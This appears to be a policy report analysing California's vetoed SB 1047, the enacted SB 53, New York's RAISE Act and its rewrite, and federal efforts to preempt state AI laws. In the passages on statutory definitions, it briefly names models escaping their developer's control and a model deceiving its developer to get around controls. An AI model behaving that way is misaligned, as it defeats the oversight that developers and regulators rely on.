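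Newsom's first objection was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous.

The criticism that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models had some merit. The bill had no equivalent of the lower threshold that Biden's order set for biological models, so a biological model trained with 10^24 operations would have been covered by the order but not by the bill. The Government Operations Agency was to revise the computing threshold every year from 2027, but it could not change the $100 million minimum training cost, which rose with inflation. That minimum would have exempted larger and larger models as computing became cheaper. If a chip performs 10^15 operations a second, 10^26 operations take about 28 million chip-hours, which cost $100 million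 at $3.60 an hour. If the price fell to $1.80, a developer could use twice as much computation before the law applied. Cheap models also improved quickly. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, which came close to leading American models on many tests, had cost under $6 million.

The bill's failure to cover smaller models, which Newsom objected to, would normally be a reason to extend a law. The veto left models of every size without state safety duties. Mowshowitz pointed out that a lower threshold would have caught the startups Newsom had worried about a few weeks earlier, when he spoke of the bill's "chilling effect". Michael Cohen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggested starting with the large models and extending the rules later. Developers of the largest models are also likely to reach a dangerous ability first, so a size threshold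 can give early warning even if it later misses cheaper imitations. A year after the veto, Newsom signed a successor bill that kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, so size was probably not his decisive objection.

Newsom also wanted rules based on how AI systems are used. He wrote that the bill did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

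This description of the bill is misleading. The safety duties fell on the developer and concerned the model as a whole, so a shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had no obligations under the bill. Newsom was right, though, that those duties didn't depend on how the model was eventually used.

Whether the law should regulate uses of AI or its developers depends on the harm. If a hospital uses AI to decide who gets treatment, the state can regulate the hospital by inspecting its records and threatening its licence. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will not follow rules on deployment, and officials may not learn of the project until it is too late. In that case the developer is the only party the law can reliably reach beforehand, especially if it plans to publish the model's weights. Mowshowitz makes this argument, and adds that rules for each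 use would burden ordinary businesses far more than SB 1047. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who disliked the bill, also worried about that burden, and noted that businesses seeking state contracts in California already had to document every use they made of generative AI. Opponents who asked for regulation of uses might therefore have liked it less than SB 1047.

Newsom's last main argument was that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Lofgren had argued the same since early August, and she welcomed the veto on those grounds in a statement from House Science Committee Democrats. Wiener called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", since leading AI researchers had helped write it. He also complained that Newsom's office had not raised its criticisms while there was still time to change the text.

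Expert authorship does not settle the matter, because other experts disagreed and the science of testing was immature, as Anthropic also thought. But SB 1047 would have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted by requiring repeatable test records, audits and incident reports. The federal AI Safety Institute, which he pointed to, relied on voluntary tests. The bill also let companies write their own protocols, which would have limited the damage if early ideas about safety proved wrong. The immaturity of testing is a stronger objection to the bill's ban on releasing a model with "unreasonable" risk, since there was no agreed way to measure that risk and a court would have had to decide after the fact.

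Many observers doubted that these were Newsom's real reasons. The journalist Kelsey Piper blamed lobbyists. Mowshowitz thought that concern for the industry or presidential ambition might also explain the veto, while Ball took at least some of the message at face value. Newsom opened the message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so the economic interest was no secret. No public evidence settles the question, though it matters for anyone drafting the next bill. Better drafting might have saved SB 1047 if Newsom meant what he wrote, but if he was mostly responding to industry pressure, only a bill that the industry resisted less would have survived.

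### A majority without a law

Overriding the veto would have taken 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. The final bill had passed the Senate with 30 votes but the Assembly with only 48. Supporters would have had to win over at least six Assembly members who had voted no or had not voted, and persuade Democrats to defy a governor of their own party.

Legislators would also have had little time to override the veto. They had finished their regular work for the year at the end of August, and the session was due to end formally on 30 November (California State Assembly, 2024). No override vote took place, and the last action listed by the tracking site FastDemocracy is "Consideration of Governor's veto pending". The legislature has not overridden any governor since about 1980, so this outcome was normal.

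SB 1047 therefore fails the enactment test, even though it won a majority in the legislature. The state where most leading American developers are based voted for a duty of care backed by audits and court orders when Congress had passed nothing comparable. The margin may slightly overstate the bill's support, since legislators who expect a veto can vote yes without having to answer for the results. Even so, Newsom alone decided the outcome, and he said he favoured regulation. Wiener could change Newsom's mind, wait for his successor or write a bill he would sign. Newsom announced a working group of experts with the veto, which gave Wiener a reason to try the third option.

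## How did SB 53 become law a year after the veto?

Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, while the experts Newsom had announced with his veto were still working. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, a year to the day after he had rejected SB 1047. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier models.

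For its first six months SB 53 was a much smaller bill. The versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that in the spring it only protected whistleblowers at AI companies and began planning for CalCompute, the public computing cluster in SB 1047. Lofgren and Eshoo had supported both ideas while opposing that earlier bill. The Senate passed this version of SB 53 by 37 to 0 on 28 May. The vote is poor evidence of support for frontier regulation, because the bill did not yet include a duty to publish safety plans or report incidents.

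### The governor's experts

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, led Newsom's Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Their final report, published on 17 June 2025, did not endorse any bill but gave Wiener an outline for one.

Newsom had said in 2024 that regulation must rest on evidence. The working group replied, in effect, that AI companies hold most of the evidence and governments should see more of it. Its report compared AI with tobacco, whose manufacturers hid what they knew about smoking and cancer. On this view, a disclosure law need not wait for proof of danger, because it is meant partly to find out how much danger there is.

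The working group suggested judging models by the risk they add beyond that of older tools such as search engines. It wanted developers to disclose their models' risks and how they were addressing them, and to report incidents to the state. Users could report incidents voluntarily. The group also favoured outside assessments and suggested protecting employees who report dangerous conduct that breaks no existing law. It advised legislators to allow for changes to both the thresholds and what they measure, since computing power might not remain a good guide to danger.

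The report probably also helped politically, because Newsom could sign a bill based on his own experts' advice without conceding that his veto had been a mistake.

### What Wiener added in July and gave up in September

On 8 July, three weeks after the report, Wiener added the main safety provisions to SB 53. Large developers would have to publish a safety protocol, report on each new model and notify the attorney general of serious incidents. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) for its hearing on 16 July describes further amendments that made the bill stricter by requiring developers to report an imminent threat within 24 hours, disclose whether they could shut a model down and, from 2030, hire an outside auditor every year. The committee chose 2030 because there were still few auditors who could do the work. It also added a revenue threshold of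 $100 million to exempt startups.

Wiener amended the bill again on 5 September, a week before the final votes. A later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), dated 11 September, attributes the narrowing of the bill since July to "opposition concerns". The main concessions were:

- Wiener removed the audits altogether.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
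- The revenue threshold for the heaviest duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The attorney general lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The state's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes to the legislature each year, starting by January 2027.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from models they use internally. They would send confidential summaries to the state.

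A less conspicuous change narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk. In the July text, the dangerous abilities included conducting or assisting in a cyberattack. In the final text, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack falls outside the definition, however much damage it does. SB 1047 had covered attacks on critical infrastructure that a model helped a person carry out.

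Some changes made the bill stricter. The casualty threshold for a catastrophe fell from more than 100 people to more than 50. The 8 July version required developers to write, implement and publish a protocol, and the final law also requires them to comply with it.

Newsom's staff took part in at least some of this drafting. In the signing announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025), Wiener thanks the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation". In 2024 Wiener had complained that Newsom's office raised its criticisms too late for him to act on them. The announcement does not identify the changes Newsom's staff wanted. The September amendments are the most likely place to find their influence, but only the timing suggests this.

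### Supporters, opponents and votes

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last amendments. It said it would have preferred a federal law but did not think AI development would pause until one passed. This was a clearer position than the one in its letter on SB 1047.

Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53, as did the Secure AI Project, a group that promotes safety rules for AI developers. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), which briefs senators before votes, listed the California Democratic Party, the state's labour federation and the University of California as supporters.

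The trade associations still opposed the bill on 11 September. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, an association of technology companies, opposed it unless it was amended further, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest text.

The Chamber of Progress's letter supports this. The group objects to a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which the final bill did not contain, and warns of heavy paperwork for startups, although the paperwork applied only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Its complaint that "catastrophic risk" is too vague is stronger, since a company has to judge for itself which risks are "foreseeable and material". But the list of events that count is short, and for risks that fall within it, a company mostly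 has to describe how it manages them.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, does not appear among the registered opponents of SB 53. In August 2025 it published a letter asking Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a testing agreement with a federal agency. The final bill includes a narrower provision that covers only incident reporting. If the federal government adopts incident-reporting rules at least equivalent to California's, the state may let developers follow those instead.

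The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on 12 September, according to the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025). A briefing from the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, printed at 10:23 that night, gives the vote as 45 to 7 and notes that no roll call was available. Its count is probably lower because fourteen members had not yet added their votes. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

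SB 53 received eleven more yes votes in the Assembly than SB 1047 and one fewer in the Senate. All seven Assembly members who voted no were Republicans, while four Republicans voted yes. Both houses passed the bill with more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, a threshold SB 1047 had missed in the Assembly.

It is hard to tell from this how much each concession mattered. Newsom signed SB 53 over the objections of several trade associations that had also fought SB 1047, so their opposition alone could not have caused the 2024 veto. But the 2025 bill was much milder, and none of the large developers had registered against it. In his signing statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he presented the law as a blueprint for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

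### What developers have to do

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to any developer that has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers.

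A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

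SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects model weights from theft. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

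Whenever a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outsiders took part. Developers may publish this information in a system card, the technical document that many companies already release with a new model.

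A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, with no public report during that time. SB 53 therefore requires large frontier developers to send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the company proposes another reasonable schedule. As under Biden's order, a company that does few assessments has little to report, although its framework must still explain how it assesses these risks.

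**Incidents.** All frontier developers must report any "critical safety incident", which the law defines narrowly, to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. These reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders will see only anonymized totals, which Cal OES must publish each year from 2027.

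SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing employees who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates.

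These protections apply only to employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees are still covered by California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. An engineer outside the safety team who reports something dangerous but legal therefore has less protection than a colleague on the team, although the working group had proposed protecting such reports.

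Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. If they do, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the originals for five years.

The statute caps fines at $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue to collect them. The $10 million figure comes from the earlier draft. The penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than one day's revenue. If the state punished one breach in ten, a fine of that size would deter only breaches worth less than $100,000 to the company,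 though one course of conduct might involve several violations.

### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | None |
| Release of dangerous models | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk remained | Allowed, with a published report |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down every copy it controls | No requirement |
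| Audits | Every year from 2026, by an independent auditor | None, but the developer must describe its use of outside assessors |
| Liability | Attorney general could seek damages and court orders | No new liability for harm; other law still applies |
| Threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent for later violations, mainly after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |
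| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who manage the risk of safety incidents |

Wiener also dropped the proposed Board of Frontier Models and the requirement that cloud companies check large customers. The duty of care survives only as an observation in the law's introductory findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", which a court cannot fine anyone for ignoring.

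The law does contain some things that SB 1047 lacked, including confidential summaries on internal use and a requirement to state publicly how far outsiders took part in testing each model. Its fines are far smaller, but the state can seek one as soon as a developer breaks its own framework, without waiting for harm or an imminent threat.

SB 53 also removed the minimum training cost, but it still leaves out the smaller models that Newsom had worried about in his veto message. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledged that these models may become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed".

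The working group got much, but not all, of what it had recommended. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes said at the signing that the law "moves us towards" the principle of "trust but verify". However, the bill had lost most of its verification in September, when the audits were removed. The remaining verification comes from whistleblowers and from assessors the companies choose to invite.

### What legal force adds to a promise

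SB 53's sponsors presented it as requiring little that the leading companies weren't already doing. In the Senate briefing, the Secure AI Project and its allies describe the framework duty as "in line with voluntary commitments that companies have already made" and the requirements on large companies as "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". The legislature's findings also describe published frameworks as an established practice among the major developers, but add that not all developers report consistently or fully enough.

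This was a sensible way to win votes, but it leaves open whether the law requires anything companies wouldn't do anyway. For a developer that already published a framework and a system card, little changed on 1 January 2026 apart from the reports to Cal OES and the stronger position of its safety staff.

The law matters more once a company wants to break a safety commitment. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to using outside testers before it releases any model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A rival announces a new product, and the developer wants to skip the tests. Before SB 53, it could have skipped them quietly, with some risk to its reputation and perhaps an FTC complaint. Now the attorney general can seek a penalty for breaking the framework. Because the breach also violates the statute, a safety employee who reports it has legal protection. If the company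 says it ran the tests, it has probably also made a false statement.

Under SB 53, the company can lawfully avoid the penalty by deleting the commitment to outside testing from its framework before it releases the model. It has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so the public may learn of the change only after the release. The report published with the model would have to disclose that no outside testers were used, which makes it hard to drop the commitment quietly. But the state can't object that the new framework is worse than the old one.

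The law also sets no standard for a company's first framework. According to the Assembly committee's September analysis, developers need only describe "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could state that it uses no outside assessors and still comply. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's reasonable-care test, which would have let a court weigh the quality of a company's protocol.

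The penalty for breaking a framework may encourage companies to promise less, since precise commitments are easier to breach than vague ones. A company that commits only to "consider appropriate safeguards" will rarely be in violation. The July text would have made vague commitments harder because it required the protocol to describe the company's methods "in specific detail", but the final law omits that phrase.

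Publication, however, puts pressure on developers to keep their frameworks strong, because researchers, customers and journalists can compare them and ask why one company has dropped a safeguard that its rivals keep. SB 53 also leaves duties under other laws intact, so someone injured by a model could cite a framework that was vague, weak or later weakened as evidence of negligence. That might give developers some reason to keep their commitments strong, but the injured person would still have to prove negligence under ordinary law, after the harm had happened.

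## How was New York's RAISE Act rewritten after it had passed?

On 12 June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a stricter bill than California's SB 53. SB 53 did not yet require developers to publish anything; Wiener added its main safety provisions nearly four weeks later. The RAISE Act's main sponsors were two Democrats, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, whose later run for Congress drew heavy spending from industry-backed groups. The Senate vote was nearly unanimous, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, and BillTrack50 lists a Republican, Tony Palumbo, among the Senate sponsors. Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed the bill in December, but only after legislative leaders had agreed to replace almost all of it.

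### The bill that passed in June

The text that both houses approved, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It covered any company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. A frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The bill also counted models made with more than $5 million of computing through knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one of similar ability.

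The distillation clause partly addressed Newsom's objection that cheap models could be dangerous too, but a company still had no duties until it had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models.

"Critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that committed a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if its own conduct was a substantial factor and it could have foreseen and prevented what that person did.

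Before deploying a frontier model, a developer had to adopt and publish a safety protocol, keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated, and put "appropriate safeguards" in place, much as under SB 1047. It also had to send the redacted protocol to the attorney general and the state's emergency services division, either of which could ask for a nearly complete version.

The strictest provision barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. As in SB 1047, the ban extended to most internal use.

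The bill gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The theft of model weights or the critical failure of a safety control could count as an incident even if nobody had been hurt, as long as it showed an increased risk of critical harm. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could ask a court to stop a violation. Unlike SB 1047, the bill did not require audits or protect whistleblowers.

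### A signature in exchange for a second bill

New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill after it has passed, through a practice called chapter amendments. The governor tells legislative leaders what she wants changed. If they agree, she signs the original bill, and the legislature passes a second bill in the next session that makes the changes. No rule obliges the legislature to follow through, but according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025), none has ever broken such a deal. Hochul has used the practice more than any of her predecessors, on roughly one bill in seven.

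The practice puts the decisive bargaining after the public vote. In California, Wiener made his concessions before the final votes on SB 53, so legislators voted on the text that became law. New York's legislators voted for one text in June, and a few leaders then negotiated another with the governor's staff. They had plenty of time, because the legislature did not deliver the bill to Hochul until 9 December, according to Open States.

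Hochul first proposed a text that copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She treated this as her best offer, and for a time the talks seemed to have stalled. Legislators then won back several provisions, and she signed the bill on 19 December, days after Trump's order against state AI laws.

Hochul wrote in her approval memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She had a point, since the release ban, like SB 1047, relied on a risk that nobody had an agreed way to measure. But negotiators could have made the ban more specific by, for example, listing the tests that a developer had to run. Instead, they deleted it and added detail to the list of subjects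 that a company's published framework must cover.

According to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), both houses had passed the second bill by 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The second bill repeals the entire original article and puts a new one in its place from 1 January 2027. The original was due to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law. On a literal reading, New York's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models was therefore in force for about a week, although there is no sign that anyone tried to use it.

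### The three texts compared

The final act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes most of its definitions and much of its wording from SB 53. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) notes some remaining differences that may affect companies trying to comply with both.

| | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended | SB 53 |
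|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest duties fall on | Companies that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report | Allowed, with a published report |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
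| Incidents that count | Events that show increased risk, even if nobody is hurt | Mostly events that cause injury, death or catastrophe | Mostly events that cause injury, death or catastrophe |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Court orders to stop a violation | Yes | No provision | No provision |
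| Rulemaking | None | The new office can add reporting and publication duties | No general power |
| Responsible body | Attorney general and emergency services division | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues | Cal OES; attorney general sues |
| Registration | None | At least every two years, with owners named and a fee | None |
| Whistleblower protection | None | None | Employees who manage the risk of safety incidents |

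### Where the final act goes further than California's

The 72-hour deadline is the best-known difference from California's law. The clock starts when a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot wait for an internal inquiry to end before reporting. Legislators kept this deadline but gave up their own definition of an incident. Under the final act, the theft of model weights counts only if someone is injured or killed, or if a catastrophe follows. The main exception to this requirement of harm is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Since both states require a warning within 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger, the 72-hour deadline matters mainly for this kind of deception and for harm that is already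 over.

Two wording changes may matter more from day to day. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it approaches each of ten subjects, while New York's version requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Vague commitments that SB 53 allows are harder to defend under New York's wording, and a company that publishes one framework for the whole country will have to meet the stricter standard. Neither state sets a minimum for the safeguards themselves.

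California has no counterpart to New York's registration requirement. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the past five years. A publicly traded company need only name owners of 50 percent or more, and most will have none. The act gives the office no stated power to refuse a filing because a model is unsafe, though the requirement otherwise resembles a licence. Failing to file carries a specific penalty of $1,000 a day, on top of any fees owed and any other applicable penalties.

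Large developers also pay for the office, in shares that the department sets. This could give the office steadier funding than agencies that depend on the annual budget have, although the state must first spend money to set the office up.

The rulemaking power may be the most valuable gain. The office can adopt rules to carry out the act and can require companies to report or publish more, including information about what happened after an incident. New York can respond to a new kind of incident without passing another law, whereas SB 53 leaves such changes to the legislature. The office probably could not use the power to bring back the release ban, since the act mentions only information. The office also answers to the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor appoints, so a governor who disliked the act could leave the power unused.

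### What the legislators lost

The legislators lost most of the provisions that would have let the state act on a dangerous model. The final act drops the release ban, the court orders, the duty to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated, and the officials' right to see a nearly complete protocol on request. A developer that redacts its framework must keep the original for five years, but the act does not expressly require it to show the original to the office. The attorney general may be able to regain some of these powers through an older New York statute that lets her ask a court to stop persistent illegality in business.

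Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that the revenue test also narrows which developers carry the heaviest duties. City & State gives the example of developers that raise millions or billions from investors but earn little, which would escape those duties. As in California, such a company still has basic reporting duties but faces no fine under the main penalty section for ignoring them. City & State adds that counting computing costs would have covered Chinese companies with low revenue, but this applies only to those that spent more than $100 million on frontier models. DeepSeek's reported figure for its V3 model was far below that.

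The rewrite also made the act stricter in some ways by adopting SB 53's lower casualty threshold, its coverage of models that escape control and its requirement for regular summaries on internal use.

### Preparing for 1 January 2027

Hochul's administration spent 2026 building the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which will run the act. The state budget includes $10.4 million for computer systems and staff, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. On 21 September, only about three months before the law was due to take effect, Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). He is Marc Gilman, previously the general counsel of a compliance technology company. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*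 adds that department staff with experience in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the act and that more full-time staff would follow.

The registration portal opened in November. Large frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January, but a state spokesperson would not say what the state would do about a company that failed to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The department's guidance asks for the summaries on internal use within 30 days of the end of each quarter. On 17 November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit dedicated to enforcing AI law, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

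Hochul also opened the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University to test AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* puts its staff at 80 researchers. The centre could supply some of the outside scrutiny that the act doesn't require, but it cannot compel a company to hand over an unreleased model. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that it can study only what companies disclose publicly. The centre is therefore a weaker check than an audit, in which the auditor sees internal records.

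### Why the act ended up so close to SB 53

The rewrite has two competing explanations. One is that bargaining with the governor removes any provision that would bind developers against their will. The other is that New York could not have enacted a law at all without aligning it with California's.

Hochul gave the second explanation herself in her signing statement, reprinted in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. She said the law built on California's and created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment as a step towards reducing a patchwork of state rules. Companies have a real interest in alignment, because two definitions of a frontier model or two formats for the same report create work without making anyone safer.

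Alignment with SB 53 cannot be why legislators voted for the RAISE Act, because both houses passed it before SB 53 contained its main duties. At most, alignment explains why the governor signed.

Alignment with California's law also doesn't explain which provisions disappeared. Different maximum fines don't add to the cost of complying with both laws, yet New York's fell by 90 percent. The release ban was cut even though it would have added a duty in New York without contradicting any in California. The 72-hour deadline and the registration rules survived, although they do complicate compliance in two states. The cuts fell mainly on the provisions with the most force, as we would expect from the filter explanation. Gounardes's office said in *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025) that technology companies had spent millions lobbying against the bill, though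 this alone doesn't show that lobbying determined what Hochul asked for.

SB 53 probably made the bargaining easier for the governor. It gave her a complete text that another Democratic governor had just signed and that no large developer had registered opposition to. Legislators could then argue over additions to a law they knew she would accept. Bores said afterwards that they had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". The additions support his claim on disclosure, but New York went no further than California in controlling releases.

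As with SB 1047, legislators may have been less committed to the release ban than the vote suggested, since they could expect the governor to rewrite the bill. They had enough votes in the Senate to override a veto, but legislative leaders chose to negotiate.

Hochul's later decisions are mixed evidence for the filter. In November 2026 she vetoed a bill requiring AI platforms to warn users that their answers may be inaccurate. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports that the bill had passed almost unanimously and that trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and others had lobbied against it. Her stated objection, that the rule would cover artistic works and might violate free-speech protections, was at least plausible. Days later she signed a five-year ban on toys with AI chatbots. In *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul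 has positioned herself* (Willard, 2026), the reporter Jon Campbell says she moved from championing AI towards scepticism as public opinion shifted. For example, she imposed her own pause on large data centres, though a milder one than the legislature had passed. A governor's filter can therefore loosen as the politics change, even under the same governor.

The next legislative session should provide a better test. Gounardes has proposed two bills that would require annual independent audits of large frontier developers and set minimum standards for their frameworks. Both were still in committee in September, when a reporter asked Hochul whether she regretted the rewrite. According to World Journal's *霍楚推進AI安全法 擬研究「緊急關閉機制」*, she did not answer directly, but said the law could be strengthened and the state would study an emergency shutdown requirement for AI systems.

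## Have attempts to block state AI laws succeeded?

California and New York wrote their frontier laws while politicians in Washington were trying to stop states from regulating AI at all. Republicans in Congress tried and failed twice in 2025 to impose a moratorium, and Trump then turned to executive orders and the courts. By early December 2026 these efforts had not overridden a frontier law, though Colorado had replaced a different kind of AI law while federal lawyers were challenging it in court.

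### The ten-year ban and the budget rules

On 22 May 2025 the House passed, by 215 votes to 214, the tax and spending bill that Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. Section 43201(c) would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law, existing or new, that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause* (Sullivan, 2025) points out that the ban sat in a part of the bill about modernizing federal computer systems. *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* (Washington Examiner) reports that it would have covered facial recognition and rules on hiring, housing and government benefits. The House offered no federal rules to replace the state and local laws.

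Republican leaders were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. The Byrd rule excludes from such bills any provision that doesn't affect the budget or affects it only incidentally. A ban on enforcing state laws neither raises nor spends federal money, so the House text was unlikely to survive in the Senate.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for building internet connections. A committee aide said the Byrd rule had prompted the change, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). By late June Cruz had added $500 million to the fund, and he said only states seeking a share of the new money would have to stop enforcing their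 AI laws.

Opponents read his draft more broadly. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025) that the condition applied to money under "this section" of federal law, which had created the whole programme. A state that refused the new money might still have lost its share of the $42.45 billion. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, cleared the text and then reopened her review. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reported that Senate Democrats announced on 27 June that she would accept the condition only if it applied to the $500 million alone. A new draft that day removed most of the ambiguity.

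The pause now met the budget rules, which the House's ban had broken, but it was much weaker because it no longer bound every state. Divided equally, $500 million comes to about $10 million a state, which California or New York could have declined in order to keep their laws. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that the link to broadband money "backfired", because advocacy groups quickly warned that the entire fund was at risk.

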